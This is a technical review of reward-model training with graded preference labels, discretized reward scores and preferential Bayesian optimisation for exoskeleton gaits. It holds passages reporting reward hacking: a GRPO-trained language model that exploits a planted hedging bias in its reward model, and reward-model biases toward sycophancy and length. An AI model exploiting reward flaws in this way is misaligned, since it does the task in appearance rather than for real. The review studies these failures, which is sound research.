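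The Bradley–Terry loss uses which response was preferred but not how strongly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three earlier losses that include the strength of the preference and proposes a replacement. Below, s is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and in the three earlier losses the first response is the preferred one.

### Three adjustments to the Bradley–Terry loss

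| Method | Loss for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(s − m) |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(s) |
| Soft label | −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s) |

The margin loss comes from Llama 2. The designers choose its margin m for each label, whereas the margin Δ of the previous section describes the judge. Meta tried m = 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels, and also smaller margins of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The small margins raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 62.5% to 63.0%, and the large ones to 62.9%. The large margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs (80.7%, against 79.1% without a margin) but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also pushed the reward model's scores towards two separate clusters.

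*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled loss, with weights m = 1, 2 or 3. It treats a "much better" comparison as if it appeared three times in the data. If one annotator calls A much better than B and three others call B slightly better than A, the weights balance and the fitted rewards are equal. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.7 with the scaled loss and 91.5 with either the ordinary loss or the margin loss. The choice of weights is fairly arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 1, 3 and 10, following an earlier model, INF-ORM.

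Soft labels replace each grade with a probability p that the winner really is better. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the method to a 2024 report from Apple and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values. The loss is smallest when σ(s) = p, so these values correspond to target reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The margin and scaled losses have no such target because, for a single pair, they keep falling as the gap grows.

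Afsharrad and colleagues object that designers must choose m or p by hand, and that none of the three losses comes from a model of how people pick a label. Hand-set values are still common. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which is about training a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, uses a default margin of k for the kth level. When several people judge each pair, designers can instead get p from their votes, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

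### Learning where one label ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues use the standard ordered-logit model from statistics, which divides the range of reward differences into intervals, one for each label. In this model, the annotator perceives the reward difference s plus random error and reports the label whose interval contains the result. The probability of a given label or a lower one is σ(ζ − s), where ζ is the upper threshold of that label's interval.

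Suppose there are five labels, the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the true difference is s = 1.

| Label for the first response | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −1.5 | σ(−2.5) = 0.08 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | σ(−1.5) − σ(−2.5) = 0.11 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) = 0.20 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.24 |
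| Much better | Above 1.5 | 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38 |

Although 1 lies in the middle of the "slightly better" interval, the most probable label is "much better" because the top interval has no upper end. Afsharrad and colleagues describe two ways to predict a label: choose the interval that contains the value, or choose the label with the highest probability. They call the two methods equivalent, but the methods give different answers in this example.

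Training fits the rewards and thresholds together by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is the negative log-probability of the observed label. With two labels and a threshold at 0, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. For the top label in the example, it is −log σ(s − 1.5), which is Llama 2's loss with a margin of 1.5. The two methods differ on the middle labels. For "slightly better", the ordered-logit loss starts rising once s exceeds 1, while the margin loss keeps falling.

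The all-threshold loss replaces the probability model with a sum of penalties, one for each threshold. Each penalty is −log σ(d), where d is the distance from s to the threshold, negative if s is on the wrong side. At s = 1, the loss is 1.23 if the true label is "slightly better" and 5.73 if it is "much worse". The ordered-logit losses are 1.41 and 2.58, so the all-threshold loss penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The formula printed in the paper gives "about equal" and "slightly better" the same loss, apparently because of an indexing error. If the experiments used that version, their results may understate how well the method works.

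The thresholds can also be symmetric, as in the example, so that swapping the two responses reverses the label. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that they must be symmetric if the ordered-logit model holds and annotators treat both positions alike. Symmetry halves the number of thresholds to learn.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Without a further constraint, there may be no best fit. Suppose every training pair's reward difference lies inside the correct interval. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number c > 1 keeps each difference in its interval and makes its label more probable. In the example, the probability of "slightly better" is 0.24. Doubling everything gives s = 2, with thresholds of 1 and 3, and raises the probability to 0.46. Multiplying by ten instead raises it to 0.99. As c grows, the loss keeps falling toward zero but never reaches it.

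This happens because the model fixes the size of the annotator's random error, so inflating the rewards has the same effect as assuming that annotators make smaller errors. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has the same weakness when a reward model ranks every training pair correctly. Contradictory labels can prevent the problem, because the loss on a reward difference outside the interval for its label increases as c grows.

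The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. In training runs on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the thresholds kept growing with λ = 0 and settled with λ = 0.1 or 1. The penalty does not guarantee a finite solution for every dataset, although Afsharrad and colleagues state that it guarantees one. The top label has no upper threshold, so if every winner were labelled "much better", the loss would still fall as the reward gaps grew. In their penalised runs, the rewards settled between roughly −4 and 2 on the training data.

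### Results with language models

The experiments used three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) and two datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 9,000 comparisons. HelpSteer3, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has about 40,000. Afsharrad and colleagues tested each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the worse response is sometimes longer or better formatted. The table gives each loss's average scores over the six combinations of model and dataset, and the number of times it came first in the 12 results.

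| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered-logit model has the best averages, but its lead is small and each result comes from a single training run. Another experiment in the same study, in which varying shares of the training labels were moved one level up or down at random, gives a rough idea of how much chance matters. The RewardBench score was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. Extra noise should not improve a model, so differences of a few points between single runs may be due to chance.

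Afsharrad and colleagues take this experiment as evidence that the learned thresholds absorb annotators' biases, but the noise was milder than this interpretation suggests. Shifting a label by one level can turn "slightly better" into "about equal" but can never reverse a preference, and both benchmarks test only the direction of the preference. When they replaced half the labels with completely random ones, the score fell to 75.7%.

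The model can also predict how strong a preference is. On HelpSteer3 validation data, about 55% of its predictions matched the label exactly and about 85% were within one level, on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained reward models with the three older losses and fitted thresholds afterwards. At best, these were within one level 48.7% of the time. Always answering "equal" would do better, at about 55%, judging by the label frequencies that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2. The older models' poor results may therefore reflect badly fitted thresholds more than a lack of information about strength.

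On RewardBench, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average reward gap of 3.8, while the ordered-logit model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but the drop in their average size is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordered-logit model's rewards small, whereas nothing fixes the scale of the Bradley–Terry model's rewards. A fair comparison of error sizes would first put both sets of rewards on the same scale.

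### What extra levels add

In the earlier *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Liu, Pan and colleagues treat each graded label as a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and train with the soft-label loss. They assume only that the average of Z equals the share of the population that prefers the first response, which they call "wisdom of the crowd". This assumption gives soft labels the kind of justification that Afsharrad and colleagues say is missing.

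Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response. If the label Z can only be 0 or 1, it must be 1 with probability 0.7, and its variance is 0.21. If Z can also be 0.5, it can take the value 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.7, but the variance falls to 0.06. With levels of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the variance can fall to 0.02. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, so the resulting bound on prediction error is at least as good.

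The theorem does not guarantee an improvement. For example, if 70% of people think the first response is much better and 30% think it is much worse, everyone picks an extreme label, and the middle levels add no information.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues generated labels from the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model and used them to train models with one and two billion parameters. The "oracle" label was the large model's exact preference probability. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

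| Labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle level gave most of the benefit. On data similar to the training set, all four kinds of label scored within a percentage point of one another. The gains are probably larger than they would be with labels from human annotators, because the simulated labels satisfy the crowd assumption by construction.

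The ordered-logit model also implies diminishing returns from adding levels to the scale. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer determines the reward difference. At s = 1, 100 three-level answers, with only the thresholds at ±0.5, carry as much information as about 126 binary answers. With all the earlier thresholds, 100 five-level answers are equivalent to about 156 binary ones. Even if annotators could report the perceived difference as an exact number, 100 answers would be equivalent to only about 170 binary ones. These figures assume that the learner knows the thresholds and that all annotators share them.

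### Using tied comparisons

Developers often discard close pairs. In HelpSteer2, annotators had no "equal" option, but Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, rounded the result, and left the 22% of pairs that scored 0 out of training. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta trained the later Llama 3 models only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". Discarding close pairs can remove more data over time. As Llama 2 improved, annotators placed a growing share of pairs in the "negligibly better / unsure" category.

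A tie is informative because it limits the reward gap. In the soft-label loss, a tie has p = 0.5, so the loss is smallest at s = 0. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on data similar to the training set rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for the Llama model and from 93.6% to 94.7% for the Gemma model. On RewardBench, the Llama model barely changed and the Gemma model gained 1.7 points, but larger shares of ties had no consistent effect. With ties alone, the models learned nothing useful, since giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

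Rao and Kupper's 1967 formula gives ties their own probability. The first response wins with probability σ(s − ln λ), the second wins with probability σ(−s − ln λ), and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Liu and colleagues reject this formula because it requires tuning λ and would need more such constants to handle five levels. The formula is the ordered-logit model with three labels and thresholds at ±ln λ. Afsharrad and colleagues answer both objections by learning the thresholds from the data, but the connection to Rao and Kupper's formula makes their approach less new than they suggest.

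### Whether annotators share the same levels

The ordered-logit model uses one set of thresholds for all annotators. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators judged the general, science and coding responses, and their averaged labels cluster around "better" in either direction. Another company's annotators judged the multilingual responses, and their labels cluster around "equal". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. If the two groups use the labels differently, shared thresholds would produce spurious differences in reward.

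Annotators also often disagree about the same pair. A common measure of agreement is weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 0.49 for the raw HelpSteer2 labels. Wang and colleagues then keep only the three most similar labels per pair and remove pairs with wide disagreement or an average label near zero. This raises kappa to 0.88, though the higher figure partly reflects the selection.

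*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports low annotator agreement, with a kappa of only 0.27, in MultiPref, a dataset that allows ties and two strengths of preference. It attributes most disagreements to unclear prompts or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. Standard reward models gave similar reward gaps to pairs that people disagreed about and pairs they agreed on. An averaged label of "slightly better" can therefore hide two groups with strong, opposite preferences, and no choice of thresholds would reveal them.

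*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids shared thresholds by comparing preference strengths only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group by strength of preference, using a signal such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. The reward model then learns reward gaps that follow these rankings. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of the data.

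## Rounding a trained reward model's scores into a few levels

Afsharrad and colleagues learned thresholds on reward differences while they trained the reward model. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) rounded the scores of a reward model that was already trained. Reward models often give different scores to equally good responses, a fault the researchers call oversensitivity. A language model trained on such scores can learn to produce whatever feature raises the score, even if the feature has no value.

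### Utility as a whole number

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the true utility of a response is a whole number. Each prompt x has m_x levels, and responses on the same level are equally good. A factual question might have two levels, right and wrong, while a request for an essay might have more. They argue that utility moves in steps because people can perceive only limited differences between responses, and that the number of steps is finite because there is a best possible and a worst possible level.

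The first reason is weaker than it seems, because a limit on perception does not sort responses into levels. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but most people can tell the first from the last. If cups that taste the same had equal utility, all 401 would have the same utility. So any division into levels must separate two neighbouring cups that nobody can tell apart.

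Differences too small for one person to notice reliably can also show up in an average over many people. If 52% of a large group prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a slightly higher score. Viswanathan and colleagues would usually attribute such a preference to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias. That explanation is convincing when the responses are the names of two tennis champions, but less so when they are two essays, one of which may be slightly clearer to almost every reader.

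### Discriminative ability and specificity

Given whole-number utility, a reward model r can fail in two ways: it can miss a real difference, or it can report a difference that does not exist. Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two separately, and treat any score gap up to a tolerance ε as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b.
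- Specificity is the probability that |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good.

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. When ε = 0, a reward model's accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs, respectively. Most benchmarks contain no equal pairs, so a model can score very well on them and still be oversensitive.

The paper's example prompt, "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", has several right answers because the singles and doubles events had different winners. The table shows how two public reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, scored seven of the eight answers in the example.

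| Answer | Correct | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, although both answers are right, and scores Farah half a point below Sock, which is a wrong answer. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on all eight answers is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

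Even small gaps between equals matter because of the way many developers train language models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each compares with the rest. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the formula. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant).

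Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose half the responses in a group name Djokovic and the other half Strýcová. Their scores differ by only 0.4, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into advantages of about +1 and −1. A group split evenly between Djokovic and Farah, whose scores differ by 18, would get the same two advantages. A group produces no signal only when all its rewards are identical.

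### Why a perfect ranking still separates equals

Viswanathan and colleagues model the score of a response as

r = s · u + d + η,

where u is the true utility, s is the gap between neighbouring levels, d is a constant, and η is an error that depends on the response. They first assume that η is uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2.

With s = 1, d = 0, and a utility of 0 for bad responses and 1 for good ones, bad responses score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. The ranges do not overlap, so every good response outscores every bad one, but two good responses almost never get exactly the same score. At ε = 0, discriminative ability is therefore 1 and specificity is 0.

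A larger tolerance trades one measure for the other. The gap between a good and a bad response is 1 plus the difference of their errors. That difference has a triangular distribution between −1 and 1, and the chance that it brings the gap down to ε or less is ε²/2. For two equally good responses, the chance of a gap larger than ε is (1 − ε)². Therefore:

- discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2
- specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε)
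- average of the two = 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is largest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero. At that tolerance, discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9, and their average is 5/6. A threshold that gives scores above 0.5 a reward of 1 and all other scores a reward of 0 achieves 1 on both measures.

This advantage depends on where the threshold falls. The following calculation isn't in the paper but uses its formulas. If the threshold is at 0.75, a quarter of good responses count as bad, so discriminative ability drops to 0.75. The threshold also separates 37.5% of pairs of good responses, putting the two responses in each of those pairs a full level apart. If good pairs and bad pairs are equally common, the average of the two measures is 0.78, which is below the 5/6 that the raw score reaches with its best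 tolerance. Any threshold more than about 0.18 from the midpoint also does worse than the raw score.

The comparison is closer when errors are normally distributed, because the two groups of scores then overlap. If the standard deviation of the errors is half the gap between levels, the raw score at ε = 0 ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly. The midpoint threshold ranks only 71% correctly but raises specificity from 0 to 73%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold still has a higher average of these two rates than the raw score at every tolerance below one level. In this example, it beats the best tolerance by about four percentage points.

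### Clustering the scores

The right threshold differs from prompt to prompt. As *RLBFF* (2025) points out, a score of −14.5 from a Bradley–Terry model means something only in relation to other responses to the same prompt. Kong and Yang knew the reward levels in advance and had labels for them, but here the algorithm must infer the levels from the scores alone. It handles one prompt at a time:

1. Score each response T times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's units on each pass. The experiments use T = 4.
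2. Estimate a mean score μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each response.
3. For each pair, compute the probability that the two scores are within Δ of each other. With m = μ_i − μ_j, v = √(σ_i² + σ_j²) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, this is Φ((Δ − m)/v) − Φ((−Δ − m)/v).
4. Start with every response in its own cluster and keep merging the most similar clusters, as long as every pair inside a merged cluster has a probability above p*. Statisticians call this complete linkage.
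5. Order the clusters by mean score and give them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

Suppose Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, and responses A, B and C have mean scores of −1, −6 and −13, each with a standard deviation of 2. The probability of equivalence is 0.96 for A and B, 0.86 for B and C, and 0.24 for A and C. The algorithm merges A and B first. C can't join them because it is too far from A, so A and B get a reward of 1 and C gets 0. If B and C were the only responses, they would tie. So whether two responses tie depends on what other responses the language model wrote.

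The final step ignores the distance between clusters, so C would also get 0 if it had scored −60. GOPO, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), goes further and uses only each response's rank. This protects training from badly scaled scores, but GOPO still gives equally good responses different ranks.

Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* using 13 handwritten prompts with labelled levels. This gave Δ = 10 for Skywork V1 and its successor V2, 5 for a third model called GRM, and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Their theory lets the gap s vary between prompts, but the algorithm uses the same Δ for all of them. This can fail even on the Wimbledon question, where ArmoRM's scores all lie within 0.053 of one another. Unless the dropout samples vary widely, a Δ of 0.08 puts right and wrong answers in one cluster. Clustering also can't correct Skywork V1's ranking of Farah below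 Sock, because it can merge the two but not reverse their order.

The extra scoring passes increased the running time of GRPO by 15%. On machines with eight H100 processors, average throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

### Results on questions with several right answers

The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 contains prompts with one or more right answers and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all the right answers to a prompt as equally good and all the wrong ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread, which worked best for the raw scores in most cases. The table shows percentages before and after clustering.

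| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The average improved for every model, but it weights both kinds of error equally. For every model except Skywork V1, clustering would worsen the average if a lost distinction counted more than about 2.6 times as much as a false one. The benchmark's standard accuracy is stricter still, because a prompt fails if even one right answer ties with a wrong one or scores below it. The benchmark's combined score, which also accounts for how far apart the right and wrong answers are, fell for all four models.

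Another result casts doubt on the size of the gain for Skywork V1. A separate test of how many dropout samples the method needs found that results hardly changed between 3 and 12 samples. But with the default of four samples, that test reports a specificity of 43.6%, while the main results report 52.5% for the same reward model. If 43.6% is right, clustering barely improved on the raw scores' 42.4%.

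The study also tried a cruder rule that split the responses to each prompt at their median score. Specificity rose to about 60%, but discriminative ability fell to about 67%, and for every model the average of the two was lower than with the raw scores. A median split puts half the responses on each side regardless of how many are correct, so it often misplaces the threshold.

### Training on a reward with a known bias

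In the theory, η behaves like random noise across responses, but its value is fixed for each response, so a language model can learn to write responses with a high η. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. It also found biases towards the styles of particular models and towards certain orders of answers.

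To study this under controlled conditions, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a bias they chose. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to prompts whose instructions a program can check. In most of the training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the rest, both were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These spurious pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset and then used it to train a language model.

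With 20% spurious pairs, training on the raw scores first improved correctness and then reduced it, while hedging became much more common. When given a riddle about something that is easy to get into but hard to get out of, the model repeated "possibly" over and over after 112 training steps. The model trained on clustered rewards answered that it was a casino, with less hedging, and its answer did not change after step 64. With 10% spurious pairs, raw scores caused a milder decline. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% spurious pairs but very badly with 20%.

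These results, averaged over three runs, are good evidence that clustering can stop a model from exploiting a small bias. The experiment's design also favors the method, because the spurious preference was much rarer than the real one. Clustering would not remove a bias that regularly moves scores by more than Δ.

### Twenty-four comparisons with ordinary reward models

The last experiment used the four public reward models without any added bias. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations with chatbots. They used a low and a high penalty for moving away from the original model, and ran each set-up three times. They tested every trained model on IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). This gave 24 comparisons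 between raw and clustered rewards, one for each combination of reward model, penalty and test.

By the paper's criterion, clustering was significantly better in 10 comparisons, no different in 14, and worse in none. Two results count as different only if their one-standard-deviation ranges don't overlap, so some large falls in score count as no difference. The table shows MATH scores for three of the reward models. The original model scored 47.2 before this training.

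| Reward model | Penalty | Raw scores | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | Low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | Low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| Skywork V1 | High | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | High | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | High | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the high penalty, the mean fell by 18 points, but this counts as no change because the standard deviation is so large. The figures are consistent with two runs that scored about 50 and one that scored about 1. Viswanathan and colleagues report that in one run the model answered the example questions in the prompt instead of the problem. They saw the same failure with ArmoRM at the low penalty, and also in models trained on raw scores. The failure may therefore be unrelated to clustering, but three runs are too few to tell.

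The clearest gain in the table is for GRM at the low penalty, where clustering raises the score from 39.5 to 45.9. The original model scored 47.2, so training still made the model worse, but less so with clustering.

Ten gains and no significant losses are still unlikely to be pure chance. But the 24 comparisons provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would, because there were only eight pairs of set-ups and each trained model was evaluated on all three tests. All the set-ups used the same base model and training algorithm. The theory is also narrow, because the proofs assume that utility has two levels, that the score rises linearly with utility, and that the errors are equally large on both levels.

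### Whether variation in reward helps training

Clustering removes variation that training may need. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound depends on reward variance, which measures how much the score varies across the responses that a language model is likely to write. It scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance becomes eight times smaller. When all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the model has almost no information about which way to change.

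This is true even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly, since it can still give all the likely responses nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a language model faster than a perfectly accurate one, if the inaccurate one scores one good response much higher than the rest.

Their main experiment used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on preferences derived from these scores, and made a sixth by compressing the scores without changing how they ranked responses. The five trained models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly, but their rewards had three to six times the variance of the compressed model's. Training with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly, even though its rankings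 were perfectly accurate. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses, and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the five imperfect models than with the compressed one, and sometimes fell.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than its amount, because variance between good and bad responses is useful and variance among equally good ones is harmful. In the uniform-error example, with a gap of 1 between levels, the errors contribute a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The difference between good and bad responses contributes p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of responses that are good, so the balance shifts as p changes during training.

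| Share of good responses | Variance between levels | Variance within levels | Share within levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.083 | 34% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.083 | 64% |

As the language model improves, more of the variance comes from errors, which would help explain why Razin and colleagues saw training go wrong only in longer runs. Perfect rounding would remove these errors, but it would also remove the signal from any group whose responses are all good. When 95% of responses are good, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

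Razin and colleagues' experiment cannot settle the dispute, because it treats every difference in ArmoRM's scores as a real difference in quality, and ArmoRM is one of the four oversensitive models, with a specificity of 35.4% on the Ties questions. Viswanathan and colleagues' training runs are more direct evidence. GRPO rescales every group to about the same variance, so in groups with at least two clusters, clustering mainly changes where the variance comes from. But the runs also drop groups with a single cluster, and the reported scores combine the two effects.

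*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found benefits from adding variance among equally scored responses. It started with rewards from automatic checks, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and added random noise with a mean of zero, so that groups with identical rewards had some variance again. On average, this method matched ordinary GRPO with about 10% of the training steps, and did 4% better after a similar amount of training. The noise is drawn separately for every response, so no style or phrasing consistently earns a higher reward from it. If this result holds more widely, variance among equally good responses is harmful mainly when it follows a feature that the language model can learn.

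### If utility is continuous

If the true utility is continuous, two different responses are equally good with probability zero. Specificity is then conditional on an event of probability zero, and overall accuracy equals discriminative ability. Rounding removes some correct distinctions and exaggerates others. If utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, responses with utilities of 0.49 and 0.51 end up a full level apart, while those with 0.51 and 0.99 tie. Designers could instead count responses as equal when their utilities are close enough, but then the number of levels depends on a choice about which differences matter, and they face the coffee cup problem again.

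Some tasks clearly have a continuous measure of success. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned to draw points and lines on images. A reward of 1 for landing within 10 units of the target, and 0 otherwise, was too sparse because the model almost never drew anything useful early in training. It used the point-marking tool only 0.23 times per sample, compared with 0.64 times under a reward that fell steadily with distance from the target. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends such graded rewards for hard problems, where every attempt would otherwise score zero, and says they are safer the closer the measure is to the actual goal. Distance from the target is very close to the goal of a drawing task, whereas the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

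## Tuning a walking exoskeleton: continuous settings placed on a grid

Comfort varies continuously too, but no instrument measures it. This is a problem for designers of lower-body exoskeletons, motorised frames that let people with leg impairments walk. Wandercraft's Atalante has 12 motorised joints, and its operator picks a gait from a precomputed library by choosing settings such as step length and step duration. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, measured how much energy users spent, but the exoskeleton does the walking, so the measurements didn't indicate comfort. They therefore asked users to compare gaits.

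Every answer requires a walk in the device, so a session produces only a few dozen answers. The learner must estimate the comfort of thousands of untried gaits from them, and the study's algorithm, CoSpar, does this with a Gaussian process. Later work in preferential Bayesian optimisation, as the field is known, has mostly kept that model and changed how the next gait is chosen.

### A probability distribution over utility functions

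Each gait x has an unknown reward f(x), which this field calls its utility. A Gaussian process assumes that, before any comparisons, the utilities of any finite list of gaits follow a joint normal distribution, here with mean zero. A kernel function sets the correlations. CoSpar's kernel is

K(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²)), times a constant.

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the utility can change. With ℓ = 3 cm, as in the step-length trials, the utilities of step lengths 1 cm apart have a correlation of 0.95, and those of step lengths 7 cm apart have a correlation of 0.07.

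The user perceives each utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation ν and prefers the gait that feels better. This gives the probit likelihood,

P(x preferred to x') = Φ((f(x) − f(x')) / (√2·ν)),

which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model but with the normal curve Φ in place of the logistic curve σ.

Suppose each utility has a prior variance of 1 and √2·ν = 1. If a user prefers a 10 cm step to a 17 cm step, the expected utility of the 10 cm step rises from 0 to 0.44 and that of the 17 cm step falls to −0.44. The expected utility of an 11 cm step also rises, to 0.38, although the user has never tried it.

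After several comparisons, the posterior (the updated distribution over utilities) is no longer normal and has no simple formula. CoSpar uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the most probable set of utilities, with the same curvature at that point. To choose the next gait, CoSpar draws one utility function at random from this distribution and selects the gait with the highest drawn utility. This rule, called Thompson sampling, tends to select gaits whose estimated utility is high or very uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, the choices concentrate on the best region.

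Users found it hard to remember more than two gaits, so they compared each gait only with the previous one. They could also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step, and CoSpar recorded the suggested gait as preferred to the current one.

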